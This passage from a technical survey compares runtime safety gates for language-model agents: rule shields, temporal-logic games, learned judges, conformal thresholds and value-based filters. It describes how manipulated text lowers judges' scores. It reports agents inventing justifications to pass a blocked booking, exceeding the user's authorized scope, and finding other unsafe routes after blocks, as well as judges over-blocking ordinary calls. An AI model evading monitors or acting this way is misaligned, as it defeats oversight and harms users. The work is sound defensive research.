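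Probably very little of this is due to the proof. A baseline that asked a language model whether each action complied also stopped every attack on ASB, although agents completed fewer tasks with it. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one by one, the attack success rate was already zero before they added formal verification. ASB therefore can't show whether the proof catches errors that the tests miss.

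### Rules with weights

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts with whole documents, such as the handbook of the software company GitLab. GPT-4o extracts each policy together with its definitions, scope and source, then translates it into logical rules. One rule is that if data is confidential and the user is not authorized, the agent does not delete it. GPT-4o then splits vague or compound rules into simpler ones and merges duplicates. Expert review of the result is optional.

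When a web agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent looks up the rules for that type of action. Language models and other tools determine whether each condition in those rules is true, for instance whether the data is confidential. Software then checks each rule against these answers.

A broken rule does not automatically block the action, however. Some extracted rules are wrong, and treating them all as absolute would stop too many harmless actions, so training on labelled examples gives each rule a weight. Let $w_1$ be the total weight of the rules that hold if the agent acts, and $w_0$ the total if it does not. ShieldAgent computes

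$$P(\text{act}) = \frac{e^{w_1}}{e^{w_1} + e^{w_0}}$$

and allows the action if $P(\text{act}) - P(\text{not act})$ is at least a threshold $\epsilon$.

Suppose a deletion breaks a rule with weight 2 and no other rule applies. Then $P(\text{act})$ is 0.12, the difference is −0.76, and ShieldAgent blocks the deletion. If another rule, with weight 3, requires the agent to delete old records on request, $P(\text{act})$ rises to 0.73 and the difference to +0.46, so the deletion goes ahead even though the user still isn't authorized. If all the rules are prohibitions, doing nothing satisfies them all and the difference can't exceed zero. The threshold then has to be zero or negative, and a negative threshold allows violations of rules with small weights. ShieldAgent is therefore closer to a trained classifier built from rules than to a classical shield.

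Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on 3,110 recorded runs of web agents, half of them safe and half made unsafe by attacks. ShieldAgent classified about 91 percent correctly, GuardAgent about 83 percent, and GPT-4o with the complete policy in its prompt about 75 percent. ShieldAgent flagged roughly 5 percent of the safe runs, which implies it missed around 13 percent of the unsafe ones. When it supervised a live agent on GitLab tasks, the share of successful runs that complied with the policies rose from 22.8 to 50.7 percent, so almost half still broke a policy.

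### A business trip as a game

*MENTOR* comes closest to the classical construction. Its running example is a short manual for booking business trips. The agent must check the distance before booking anything, may not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left. In the example, a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason.

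For a route from $x$ to $y$, the first two rules and the task itself become three formulas:

- $\neg(train(x,y) \lor flight(x,y))\ W\ checked(x,y)$: no booking before the distance check.
- $G(short(x,y) \to G\,\neg flight(x,y))$: once a check has returned less than 500 km, no flight on this route.
- $F(train\_ok(x,y) \lor flight\_ok(x,y))$: a confirmed booking before the run ends.

The shield tracks each route separately, so checking the distance to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. The third formula is an obligation, which a gate normally can't enforce. But the agent has to end each run with a call named `done`, and the shield can block that call until every obligation is met.

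The business-class rule concerns an argument of the call, so it becomes a separate constraint. If the class is "business", the history must show both an urgent reason and that no economy seats are available. An SMT solver can check such constraints and search for argument values that satisfy them.

Language models write all of this in three roles: translator, evaluator and orchestrator. The translator drafts the formulas and constraints from the manual. The evaluator, working from the same manual, invents sample runs and labels each as compliant or not. Ordinary software compares these labels with the draft's verdicts and sends disagreements back. The translator can revise the draft or dispute a label, and the orchestrator settles any remaining disagreements. The loop stops when the labels and verdicts match or after a fixed number of rounds.

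The formulas then become a game between the agent and its environment, solved in advance as in the example of the icy road. Each state of the game records which requirements are still open. In each state, the software marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule at once or makes a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if it brings an open obligation closer to completion. For the three formulas above, this gives:

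| Situation | Unsafe calls | Progressing calls |
|---|---|---|
| Distance unknown | Any booking, `done` | Distance check |
| Under 500 km | Flight, `done` | Train |
| At least 500 km | `done` | Flight or train |
| At least 500 km, booking confirmed | None | `done` |

A call can be harmless but useless. For example, if the agent checks the distance a second time, the shield lets the call run and adds a reminder that the booking is still missing.

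A language model called the labeler translates ordinary sentences into the terms of the game, such as "short". It reads the user's request once and records the origin, the destination, the class and whether the user gave an urgent reason. When the distance tool returns prose, the labeler picks one of the declared labels, or none. After that, the evaluation of each call is deterministic.

In the example, the agent tries to book a train and then a flight, and the shield blocks both because the distance is unknown. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 km, and then requests a business-class flight. A flight would be progress, but business class breaks the argument constraint, so the shield blocks the call and suggests the same flight in economy. The agent books that flight and ends the run.

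The shield can apply its verdicts in two ways. The prompt version returns a message with the relevant sentence of the manual and a specific call to make next. The token version also intervenes while the model writes a call. It masks the names of unsafe tools and raises the probability of tokens leading to a call that would make progress, with a larger increase each time the agent ignores that call.

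The bonus matters because a mask only redistributes probability among the remaining options. Suppose each tool name is one token, and the model gives the two booking tools 90 percent, the distance check 2 percent and other permitted tools 8 percent. The mask alone raises the distance check to 20 percent. Adding the initial bonus of 0.5 used in the experiments raises it to $0.52/0.60$, or 87 percent. The shield still checks the finished call, because two arguments that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together.

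### What happens after a block

Miculicich and colleagues measured how the response to a violation affects the outcome. They ran VeriGuard on ASB with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 61.7 percent of tasks when it was not under attack.

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
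| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain, and block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

If the agent gets an explanation but isn't blocked, it can still go ahead with the action. Blocking the action without explaining why is safe, but the agent loses about a third of the tasks.

The experiments with MENTOR show how those failures happen. In a version of the business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in 5 of these runs the agent booked no flight. In an airline task, the learned judge DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because it wrongly judged that the agent needed the user's confirmation for them. DynaGuard receives only the calls that went through, so it had no record of the ones it had already blocked.

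Progent's generated rules, by contrast, were too permissive. They checked that the travel class was a valid option, but not whether business class was allowed. When the booking tool rejected a booking for lack of an urgent reason, agents often invented one. MENTOR's shield takes the reason from the user's request rather than the agent's call, so an invented reason doesn't help.

MENTOR's developers compared the methods on their own benchmark, MANTRA. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded, averaged over four open-weight models. "Operations" covers tasks such as installing software safely, and "Sneaky Sasquatch" includes treating patients.

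| Method | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 56% | 51% | 31% | 45% |
| AgentSpec | 65% | 48% | 39% | 51% |
| Progent | 58% | 48% | 34% | 46% |
| DynaGuard | 36% | 48% | 26% | 36% |
| MENTOR, prompt | 76% | 72% | 48% | 65% |
| MENTOR, token | 69% | 70% | 49% | 63% |

Some results differ from the averages. With Qwen3.6, the strongest of the four models, AgentSpec came first on Operations with 84 percent, against 79 percent for MENTOR's prompt version. MENTOR's translation loop also produced the AgentSpec rules, although rules from AgentSpec's generator did about as well.

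The main results count a task as a success only if all five runs succeed, because a company that runs the same workflow every day needs consistency as well as a good average. By this measure, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 62 to 77 percent on Operations, from 49 to 63 on Sneaky Sasquatch, from 21 to 40 on retail tasks and from 34 to 61 on airline tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained between 3 and 14 points. The standard errors are five to eight points, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. On AgentOrca, a benchmark from another group, Qwen3 with the prompt version improved from 37 to 80 percent in banking and from 23 to 92 percent in healthcare.

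Guidance works only if the agent follows it. In one Sneaky Sasquatch task, the small model Llama 3.1 tried to give milk to a patient with low magnesium without checking the inventory. The prompt version blocked the call and named the inventory check as the next step, but the model tried other calls, repeated the blocked one and left the patient untreated. With the token version, the model checked the inventory and served cheese. This version needs access to the model's token probabilities, and developers have to adapt it to each model's format for tool calls.

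### Where the guarantee ends

The game's guarantee applies to the formulas, so the shield enforces the manual's rules only if the formulas capture what the manual means. MENTOR's loop provides evidence that they do, but doesn't prove it. The translator and the evaluator work from the same text, and in the experiments both ran on Claude Opus 5, so they may misread it in the same way. If the company writes "under 500 km" to mean the round trip and both roles take it to mean one way, all the sample runs will agree with the formulas, and the shield will enforce the wrong limit.

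Results depend heavily on which model writes the rules. The Qwen3 agent succeeded in three runs out of three on 64 percent of Operations tasks with rules written by Opus 5, but on only 34 percent with rules written by a Claude Sonnet model. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. They rate the certainty of most of their review's main findings as very low, so this range may not hold for newer models or for temporal logic.

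Expert review helped the household robots, but experts also misread temporal logic. The robot and travel papers both cite a 2023 study of such misconceptions by Greenman and others. Yang and colleagues conclude from it that experts find checking a formula easier than writing one, while MENTOR's developers cite it as evidence that formalization is hard even for experts.

In one example, *Plug in the Safety Chip* translates "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" into a formula with a slightly different meaning, because it uses the ordinary "until" instead of the weak one. The sentence allows a robot to leave both the pie and the fish alone, but the formula requires the fish to end up in the fridge eventually. A robot asked only to fetch a book could therefore not finish its task without putting the fish away.

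Even a correct formula needs correct labels. If the labeler labels a 700 km route as "under 500", the shield forbids every flight on it and steers the agent towards the train. Guidance can make such an error worse, because the agent receives a definite instruction to do the wrong thing. On Sneaky Sasquatch, two agents succeeded in all three runs on 79 to 80 percent of tasks when GPT-4.1 did the labelling. The rate fell to between 2 and 9 percent with any of five open-weight models. A four-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's labels reached 60 to 68 percent, close to GPT-4.1 mini. On retail tasks, the choice of labeler hardly mattered.

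On MANTRA, the shield stopped blocking `done` after 25 calls, so an agent that kept stalling could eventually quit without meeting its obligations. Like Progent, MENTOR doesn't check what the agent tells the user, so an agent that booked the right flight could still report the wrong departure time.

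## Learned judges and calibrated thresholds

A judge that looks for personal data under P1 can return a score for each text instead of the single label that MENTOR's labeler assigns. The score lets the developer choose how strict the gate should be.

### Scores, thresholds and the best possible trade-off

The judges in Ray's experiments rate each action between 0 (clearly compliant) and 1 (clearly a violation), and the gate blocks every action whose score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-block rate. Suppose a judge gives emails only three scores:

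| Score | Share of violating emails | Share of compliant emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% |
| Medium | 20% | 15% |
| Low | 10% | 80% |

If the gate blocks only high-scoring emails, it misses 30 percent of violations and blocks 5 percent of compliant emails. If it also blocks medium-scoring ones, it misses 10 percent of violations and blocks 20 percent of compliant emails. To miss only 5 percent of violations, it would also have to block a random half of the low-scoring emails, and it would then block 60 percent of compliant emails.

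No other rule based on this score does better. Catching one more percentage point of the violations adds 0.07 percentage points of false blocks among the high scores, 0.75 among the medium ones and 8 among the low ones. Blocking high scores first and low scores last therefore gives the fewest false blocks for any miss rate. Ray applies the general form of this argument, the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, to gates. The best achievable pairs of error rates form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and no wrapper that receives only the same score can improve on it.

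A second judge that rereads the email can beat the curve, because it has the text as well as the first judge's score. More context can't make the best possible rule worse, but a real model may use it badly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the judge checking commands for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, performed worse when it also received the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls.

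Researchers often summarize a judge by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random violation scores higher than a random compliant action, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The judge in the table has a high AUC of 0.90, but it can reach a miss rate of 5 percent only by blocking most compliant emails. Ray therefore recommends stating a target as a pair of error rates, such as at most 5 percent misses with at most 10 percent false blocks.

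The error rates of combined judges can't be predicted from their individual error rates alone. Suppose two judges each miss 10 percent of violations and wrongly flag 5 percent of compliant actions, and the gate blocks any action that at least one of them flags. The combined miss rate can be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, and the false-block rate from 5 to 10 percent, depending on how often the two judges make the same mistakes.

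### Errors over a whole run

If a run contains $H$ violating proposals and the judge misses each one independently with probability $\beta$, the chance of at least one miss is

$$1 - (1-\beta)^H.$$

If a judge misses 5 percent of violations, and its misses are independent, it has a 64 percent chance of letting through at least one of 20 violating proposals. If each of the 20 proposals has only a 10 percent chance of violating the policy, the risk is $1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.05)^{20}$, or about 10 percent. To keep the risk at 5 percent when all 20 proposals are violations, the judge's miss rate could be no higher than 0.26 percent.

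In practice, a judge's misses are rarely independent. If an agent proposes the same email 20 times and the judge always gives it the same score, the risk of at least one miss stays at 5 percent, the same as for a single proposal. If no two misses ever occurred together, the risk would be 20 times 5 percent, or 100 percent. A developer who doesn't know how the misses overlap can only rely on this sum, called the union bound, as an upper limit on the risk.

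False blocks also accumulate over a long run. Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4 percent on its employees' tool calls. If such errors were independent, a run with 500 harmless calls would have an 87 percent chance of at least one false block. Claude Code therefore lets the agent try another approach after a block, and brings in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

### A threshold with a certificate

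Conformal calibration sets the threshold from examples, without any assumption about how the judge works:

1. The developer finishes the judge, including the wording of its prompt.
2. The judge scores $n$ violating actions that played no part in its development.
3. For a target miss rate $\delta$, the developer computes $k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor$ and uses the $k$-th smallest of these scores as the threshold. If $k$ is zero, the gate blocks everything.

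With 99 violations and a target miss rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the fifth-smallest score. The gate then misses a new violation only if that violation's score is among the five lowest of all 100. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the probability of a miss is at most 5 percent. This guarantee holds even with a poor judge, but a poor judge blocks more compliant actions than a good one.

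*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) stresses that the 5 percent miss rate is an average over calibration sets as well as new actions. With 99 violations and no tied scores, about 44 percent of calibration sets produce a threshold whose true miss rate is above 5 percent. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at most 5 percent needs at least 59 violations, even with the threshold set at the lowest score among them, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5 percent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) takes a similar approach to false alarms, and its method abstains when the sample is too small to support the chosen error rate.

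Longer runs need more data. If the risk of a 20-step run is limited to 10 percent, the union bound allows 0.5 percent per step, and with fewer than 199 violations to calibrate on, the gate would block everything. Ray also gives a version that treats each run as one example, represented by the lowest score among its violations. This avoids dividing the target by the number of steps, but it requires whole runs to be exchangeable.

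Conformal risk control extends the method from simple misses to any loss $L$ between 0 and 1 that never rises as the gate becomes stricter. *CARE* (2026), which applies it to medical summaries, chooses the least strict setting for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n L_i + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted average loss. For the payment assistant, the loss could be the share of the account balance that a missed transfer takes, so that a missed 10 euros would count less than a missed 10,000.

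One can also calibrate the threshold on compliant examples, as *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) does to limit unnecessary interventions during text generation. The certificate then covers false blocks, but the miss rate depends on the judge's quality.

### When the certificate no longer applies

Exchangeability holds if the calibration examples and the later violations come independently from the same distribution. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists common ways to break it, such as picking difficult test cases by hand or updating the agent after calibration. Developers can also break it by tuning the judge on the calibration data, so *SafeCommit* (2026) requires them to freeze the prompt and the score weights before calibration. If the mix of cases shifts only mildly and the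 developer can estimate the shift, reweighting the calibration examples can correct for it.

Another approach keeps adjusting the gate during use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which controls long-run risk without assumptions about the distribution. This helps with frequent, small errors, but limiting the long-run average offers little protection against a single severe error, such as a transfer that empties an account.

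Deliberate manipulation is harder to correct for. An attacker may control part of the text the judge reads. If the attacker changes that part so that violations get lower scores, new violations are no longer exchangeable with the ones used for calibration, and the ranking argument fails even though the action and its harm stay the same. Ray shows that if manipulation can raise the miss rate by at most $\eta$ per step, the certified risk of a run rises from $\delta$ to at most $\delta + H\eta$.

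To see how large the effect can be, Ray added one short passage to the text of 35 violations and kept the threshold at 0.5. For 8 of 11 judges, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The other three, including two Claude models, showed no detectable increase. A developer could compensate by calibrating to a target of $\delta/H - \eta$, but if $\eta$ is 0.2 and the original target is 10 percent, the adjusted target is negative and the gate has to block everything. This adjustment also requires a proven upper limit on $\eta$, which a test of one passage can't provide.

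Showing the judge less untrusted text is more practical. Claude Code's judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results, where most hostile text would arrive. The gates for the daily cap and revocation don't use a judge, so this kind of manipulation can't affect them.

### Twenty-three judges on the same test

Ray compared 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. No judge was significantly better than the reference model, Gemma 2 9B, which scored 0.813. Larger models did not consistently beat smaller ones. But with so few items, the comparison could typically detect only differences of about 0.10 or more.

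The judges also lacked context, and some of the attackers' goals look harmless unless one knows that a stranger wrote them. Judges from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with the labels. The AUCs therefore don't show how well these models could judge real tool calls.

Ray repeatedly split the items in half for calibration, which left 17 or 18 violations for setting the threshold. At a target of 5 percent, $k$ is zero for a sample of this size, so all 23 judges had to block everything. Calibrating on more violations would fix this. At a target of 10 percent, the threshold is the lowest score in the sample, and Gemma 2 missed about 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of ordinary requests.

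On a curated set of 60 tool calls, some judges did much better. At the 10 percent target, a 7-billion-parameter model missed 6.4 percent of violations and blocked only 3 percent of compliant calls. A related 3-billion-parameter model had a similar miss rate but blocked 58 percent of them, and a half-billion-parameter model blocked every call.

### Static tests and live agents

These tests score a fixed list of items. Ray also ran a small agent on AgentDojo with attacks present, 949 times without a gate and 949 times with each of two gates:

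| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The drop in attacks with the 7B judge could be chance. The 3B judge clearly reduced them, but blocking 78 percent of calls at random would also cut the rate to about 1 percent if each attack needed one call and the agent never retried. Much of the effect may therefore come from how many calls the judge blocked rather than which ones. On office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, the 3B judge blocked 85 percent of calls and lowered the completion rate from 26.4 to 16.3 percent.

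The static scores predicted the live results poorly. Gemma 2 had an AUC of .92 on the banking instructions, but as a live gate it blocked 35 percent of banking calls and reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 in 144 runs. The 3B judge had an AUC of .44 on the Slack instructions, worse than guessing, yet its live gate cut successful attacks from 25 to 3 in 105 runs. The static scores are based on only nine banking attacks and five Slack attacks, and the live judges scored tool calls instead of instructions.

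Even a large static test on real tool calls could mislead, because it doesn't show how the agent reacts to a block. Ray proves this with two imaginary agents, A and B, that each make two proposals, all of which get the same score from the judge. If the gate allows the first proposal, both agents follow it with a harmless one. If the gate blocks it, A's second proposal is still harmless, but B's may be a new violation. Recordings made without a gate can't distinguish the two agents, but a gate that must prevent every violation needs one block for A and two for B.

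A gate can block fewer compliant proposals at the same risk limit if it takes the agent's reaction to a block into account. In another of Ray's models, the agent tries once more after a block. The second attempt is a violation 60 percent of the time if the first one had a high score and 2 percent of the time if it had a low score, but the judge gives the second attempt the same score in either case. With the risk per run limited to 5 percent, the best gate that remembers the first score blocks an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per run, compared with 1.14 for the best gate that only applies score thresholds, without memory.

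Ray finds the best gate by treating it as the agent in a CMDP that minimizes false blocks subject to a limit on risk. The small model can be solved exactly, but a developer would first have to run live tests to learn how the real agent reacts to blocks. Ray tested one small agent against one type of attack, and the results still need independent replication. Dantas and colleagues attribute the low task success in *The Verifier Tax* to a similar reaction, in which blocked agents found other unsafe routes.

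### Guard models

Several developers have trained judges specifically for safety. Ray tested one of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3, which was built to classify harmful content. It caught 85 percent of the violations in the curated set and blocked 9 percent of compliant calls. On the AgentDojo instructions, it caught only 54 percent of violations and blocked 10 percent of compliant calls. An instruction to send money contains no harmful content, so a content classifier is unlikely to flag it.

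Newer guard models judge individual tool calls. *ToolSafe* (2026) compares its model, TS-Guard, with Llama Guard 3, GPT-4o and guards built for agents. It also tests guards on live agents that receive the guards' feedback. *StepGuard* (2026) also tests guards on live agents, keeping the agent and tasks the same and changing only the guard.

The StepGuard team examined all 575 errors its model made on static benchmarks: 307 false alarms and 268 misses. In about 26 percent of the false alarms, the context was suspicious but the agent had handled it safely. In another 21 percent, the model mistook poor work, such as inefficient planning, for a safety risk. The misses were more varied, with misunderstood or malicious uses of tools accounting for 17.5 percent and violations of authorization or privacy for another 17.5 percent.

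### A judge in daily use

Claude Code's judge works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage reads the same input again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for both:

| | False blocks, 10,000 ordinary calls | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
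| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 100,000 calls the second stage avoids about 8,100 false blocks but lets through about 10 more dangerous actions. The miss rate was measured on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

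In August 2026 Anthropic made the judge the default on several subscription plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the judge with human approval. A research vendor inserted one clearly dangerous command into the approval requests of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, and the judge blocked 89 percent. The testers might have been more careful with their own projects. They also became less attentive, and their rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

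Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the judge, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack agents through hidden instructions, and none succeeded with the judge active. But without the judge, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent, so the test provides little evidence of how much the judge contributes.

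The first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, was far less favourable. It used 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 142 went beyond what the user had authorized, and Claude Code let 81 percent of those through. The prompts targeted the judge's main weakness, so this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer versions may do better.

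Many of these actions never reached the judge. Claude Code allows edits to files inside the project without consulting the judge, since users can review and undo them. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 70.3 percent and a false-block rate of 31.9 percent among calls that the judge did check. These figures imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions bypassed the judge, so changing its threshold could not have stopped them.

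## Filters that predict the consequences of an action

Even a judge that recognizes every violation can allow a call that makes a later violation unavoidable. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopping agent that must bring a cart below $50 before checkout. The cart holds seven items worth $469.89, and the agent may remove five. A Llama model with eight billion parameters removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47, then two more, and ended at $118.98. The third removal lowered the total, as every removal did, but it made the budget impossible to meet because the two cheapest items left cost $34.00 and $16.99, or $50.99 together.

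A classical shield would find such dead ends by searching backwards through a model of the environment, but such a model is rarely available for language-model agents. Dantas and colleagues rank enforcing safety across whole plans among the most important open problems. Researchers have tried to replace the missing model with a learned value, probabilities estimated from recorded runs, or a simulator that tries out each call.

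### Learning how close failure will come

Pandya and colleagues give each state $s$ a margin $\ell(s)$, its distance from failure, which is negative once failure has occurred. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The agent knows the state only through text, and $z$ stands for its encoded history of observations and actions. The safety value is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to avoid failure:

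$$V(z) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t).$$

If the value is negative, failure will come whatever the agent does. The value of an action $a$ depends on the next state $s'$ and the agent's next view $z'$:

$$Q(z,a) = \min\big\{\ell(s'),\ \mathbb E[V(z')]\big\}, \qquad V(z) = \max_a Q(z,a).$$

The filter allows an action if $Q$ is positive. Otherwise, a fallback policy replaces it with the action that has the highest $Q$. The filter learns its corrections, whereas MENTOR's suggestions come from a solved game.

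Because the filter's test uses an expected value, it is weaker than a shield's worst-case search. On the icy road, suppose that Parked has a margin of 1, Fallen has a margin of −1, and braking at Edge fails one time in ten. Braking there then has an expected margin of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so the filter would let the car drive to Edge.

To train the filter, called ReGuard, Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters so that its scores for the next token serve as $Q$-values. A simulator reports the true margin after each action. Training uses a discounted version of the recursion, because repeated updates then converge:

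$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\big\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big\}.$$

Discounting also makes the filter give less weight to distant failures. Suppose an action leads to 19 steps with a margin of 5 and then to certain failure with a margin of −1. The true value is −1, but with $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the experiments, the discounted value is about +0.04, and the filter allows the action. This probably matters little in the driving test, where a crash becomes unavoidable only a few steps before it happens, but it could matter for an agent that works for hours.

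In that test, a simulated car moves at a constant 10 metres per second past two obstacles. Every half second, the controller reads a description of distances and angles and steers left, right or straight ahead. Refusing to act would not help, because the car can't stop. The table shows the results when each controller drives by itself.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that receives the exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
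| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same small model, trained on another model's safety judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard's monitor is less reliable than its steering. The monitor approved 99 percent of the actions from which ReGuard's fallback policy could recover, but flagged only 56 percent of the actions from which it could not. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the fallback policy's ability to recover.

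They also placed filters around three Llama agents of different sizes. One filter used a monitor trained to predict whether the *next* step would cause a crash, and ended the run at every alarm. It had the lowest failure rate, because a stopped simulation can't crash, but it didn't increase the number of runs that reached the goal. Adding a fallback policy barely helped because the alarms came too late, even though that policy reached the goal 81.9 percent of the time when it drove the whole time. ReGuard, which learned its monitor and fallback together, had the highest success rate with all three agents.

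The shopping test is much smaller, with only eight carts. ReGuard met the budget for seven, compared with four or five for untrained Llama models, but GPT-4o also met it for seven without any training. The value formula also doesn't quite fit this task. The example cart starts $419.89 over budget, so its smallest margin is negative from the start, but the test counts only the final total.

In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a driver, played by another language model. Its advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 percent. With a driver who did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent, the rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent. However, ReGuard received the correct steering direction from the controller that knew the exact position, so the test mainly measured how well it could persuade the driver.

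### Estimating risk from recorded runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, does not need a simulator if there are recordings of the agent at work. It uses the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination is an abstract state.
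2. Software counts the transitions between these states in recorded runs. If a state occurred $n_i$ times, has $k_i$ possible successors and led to state $j$ in $n_{ij}$ cases, the estimated probability is $(n_{ij}+1)/(n_i+k_i)$. The added 1 keeps a possible but unseen transition from getting a probability of zero.
3. A model checker computes the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from each abstract state.
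4. At run time, the monitor looks up the current state and intervenes if this probability is below a threshold $\theta$.

Suppose a robot with the stove on finishes safely 80 percent of the time and leaves the kitchen 20 percent of the time. Once away, it returns in time 70 percent of the time. If $x$ is the probability of staying safe when the robot is in the kitchen, then $x = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.7x$, so $x$ is about 0.93. When the robot is outside the kitchen, the probability is $0.7x$, or about 0.65. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot may cook, but leaving the kitchen triggers the monitor.

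The statistical guarantee has the form

$$\Pr\big(|\hat P_{\text{safe}} - P_{\text{safe}}| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the true probability of staying safe and $\hat P_{\text{safe}}$ the estimate. Wang and colleagues calculate the required data for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Even with enough data, an estimate of 0.86 would then mean only that the true probability probably lies between 0.76 and 0.96, on either side of a threshold of 0.9.

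For the household tasks, the guarantee requires between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs. For driving, the number would be impractical because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore dropped the added 1 for driving. This reduces the requirement to between 185 and 1,016 runs, but it gives a probability of zero to any transition that never occurred. The experiments used only 30 runs per task or scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the models they tested.

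The bound covers errors in estimating the transition probabilities, but it assumes that the next abstract state depends only on the current one. If the abstract states are poorly chosen and break this assumption, more data would not fix the problem. In the stove example, a robot that has been away for one minute is in the same state as one that has been away for nine, so both get the same risk. Adding a countdown to the state would fix this, as Wang and colleagues do for traffic laws with deadlines.

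In tests on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the household monitor either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt. The agent could ignore the warning.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Warning at 0.9 was safer and more useful than stopping at 0.5. Stopping at 0.9 prevented nearly all violations, but it also kept the agent from completing more than four fifths of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. The figures may also overstate how safe stopping is, because the test run ends at that point, while a real robot that halts with the stove on leaves a fire hazard.

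The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't contain a language model. At a threshold of 0.7, the monitor warned of the violation in all seven unsafe scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. Three of the seven came less than a second ahead, and the shortest left less time than the 0.1 seconds the monitor needs for its calculation.

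### Trying the call on a copy

Most gates assume that the agent starts in a safe state. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that takes control of a power grid when some lines are already overloaded. If clearing the overloads takes several steps, a gate that requires each action to leave the grid fully safe blocks the first step, and the grid never recovers.

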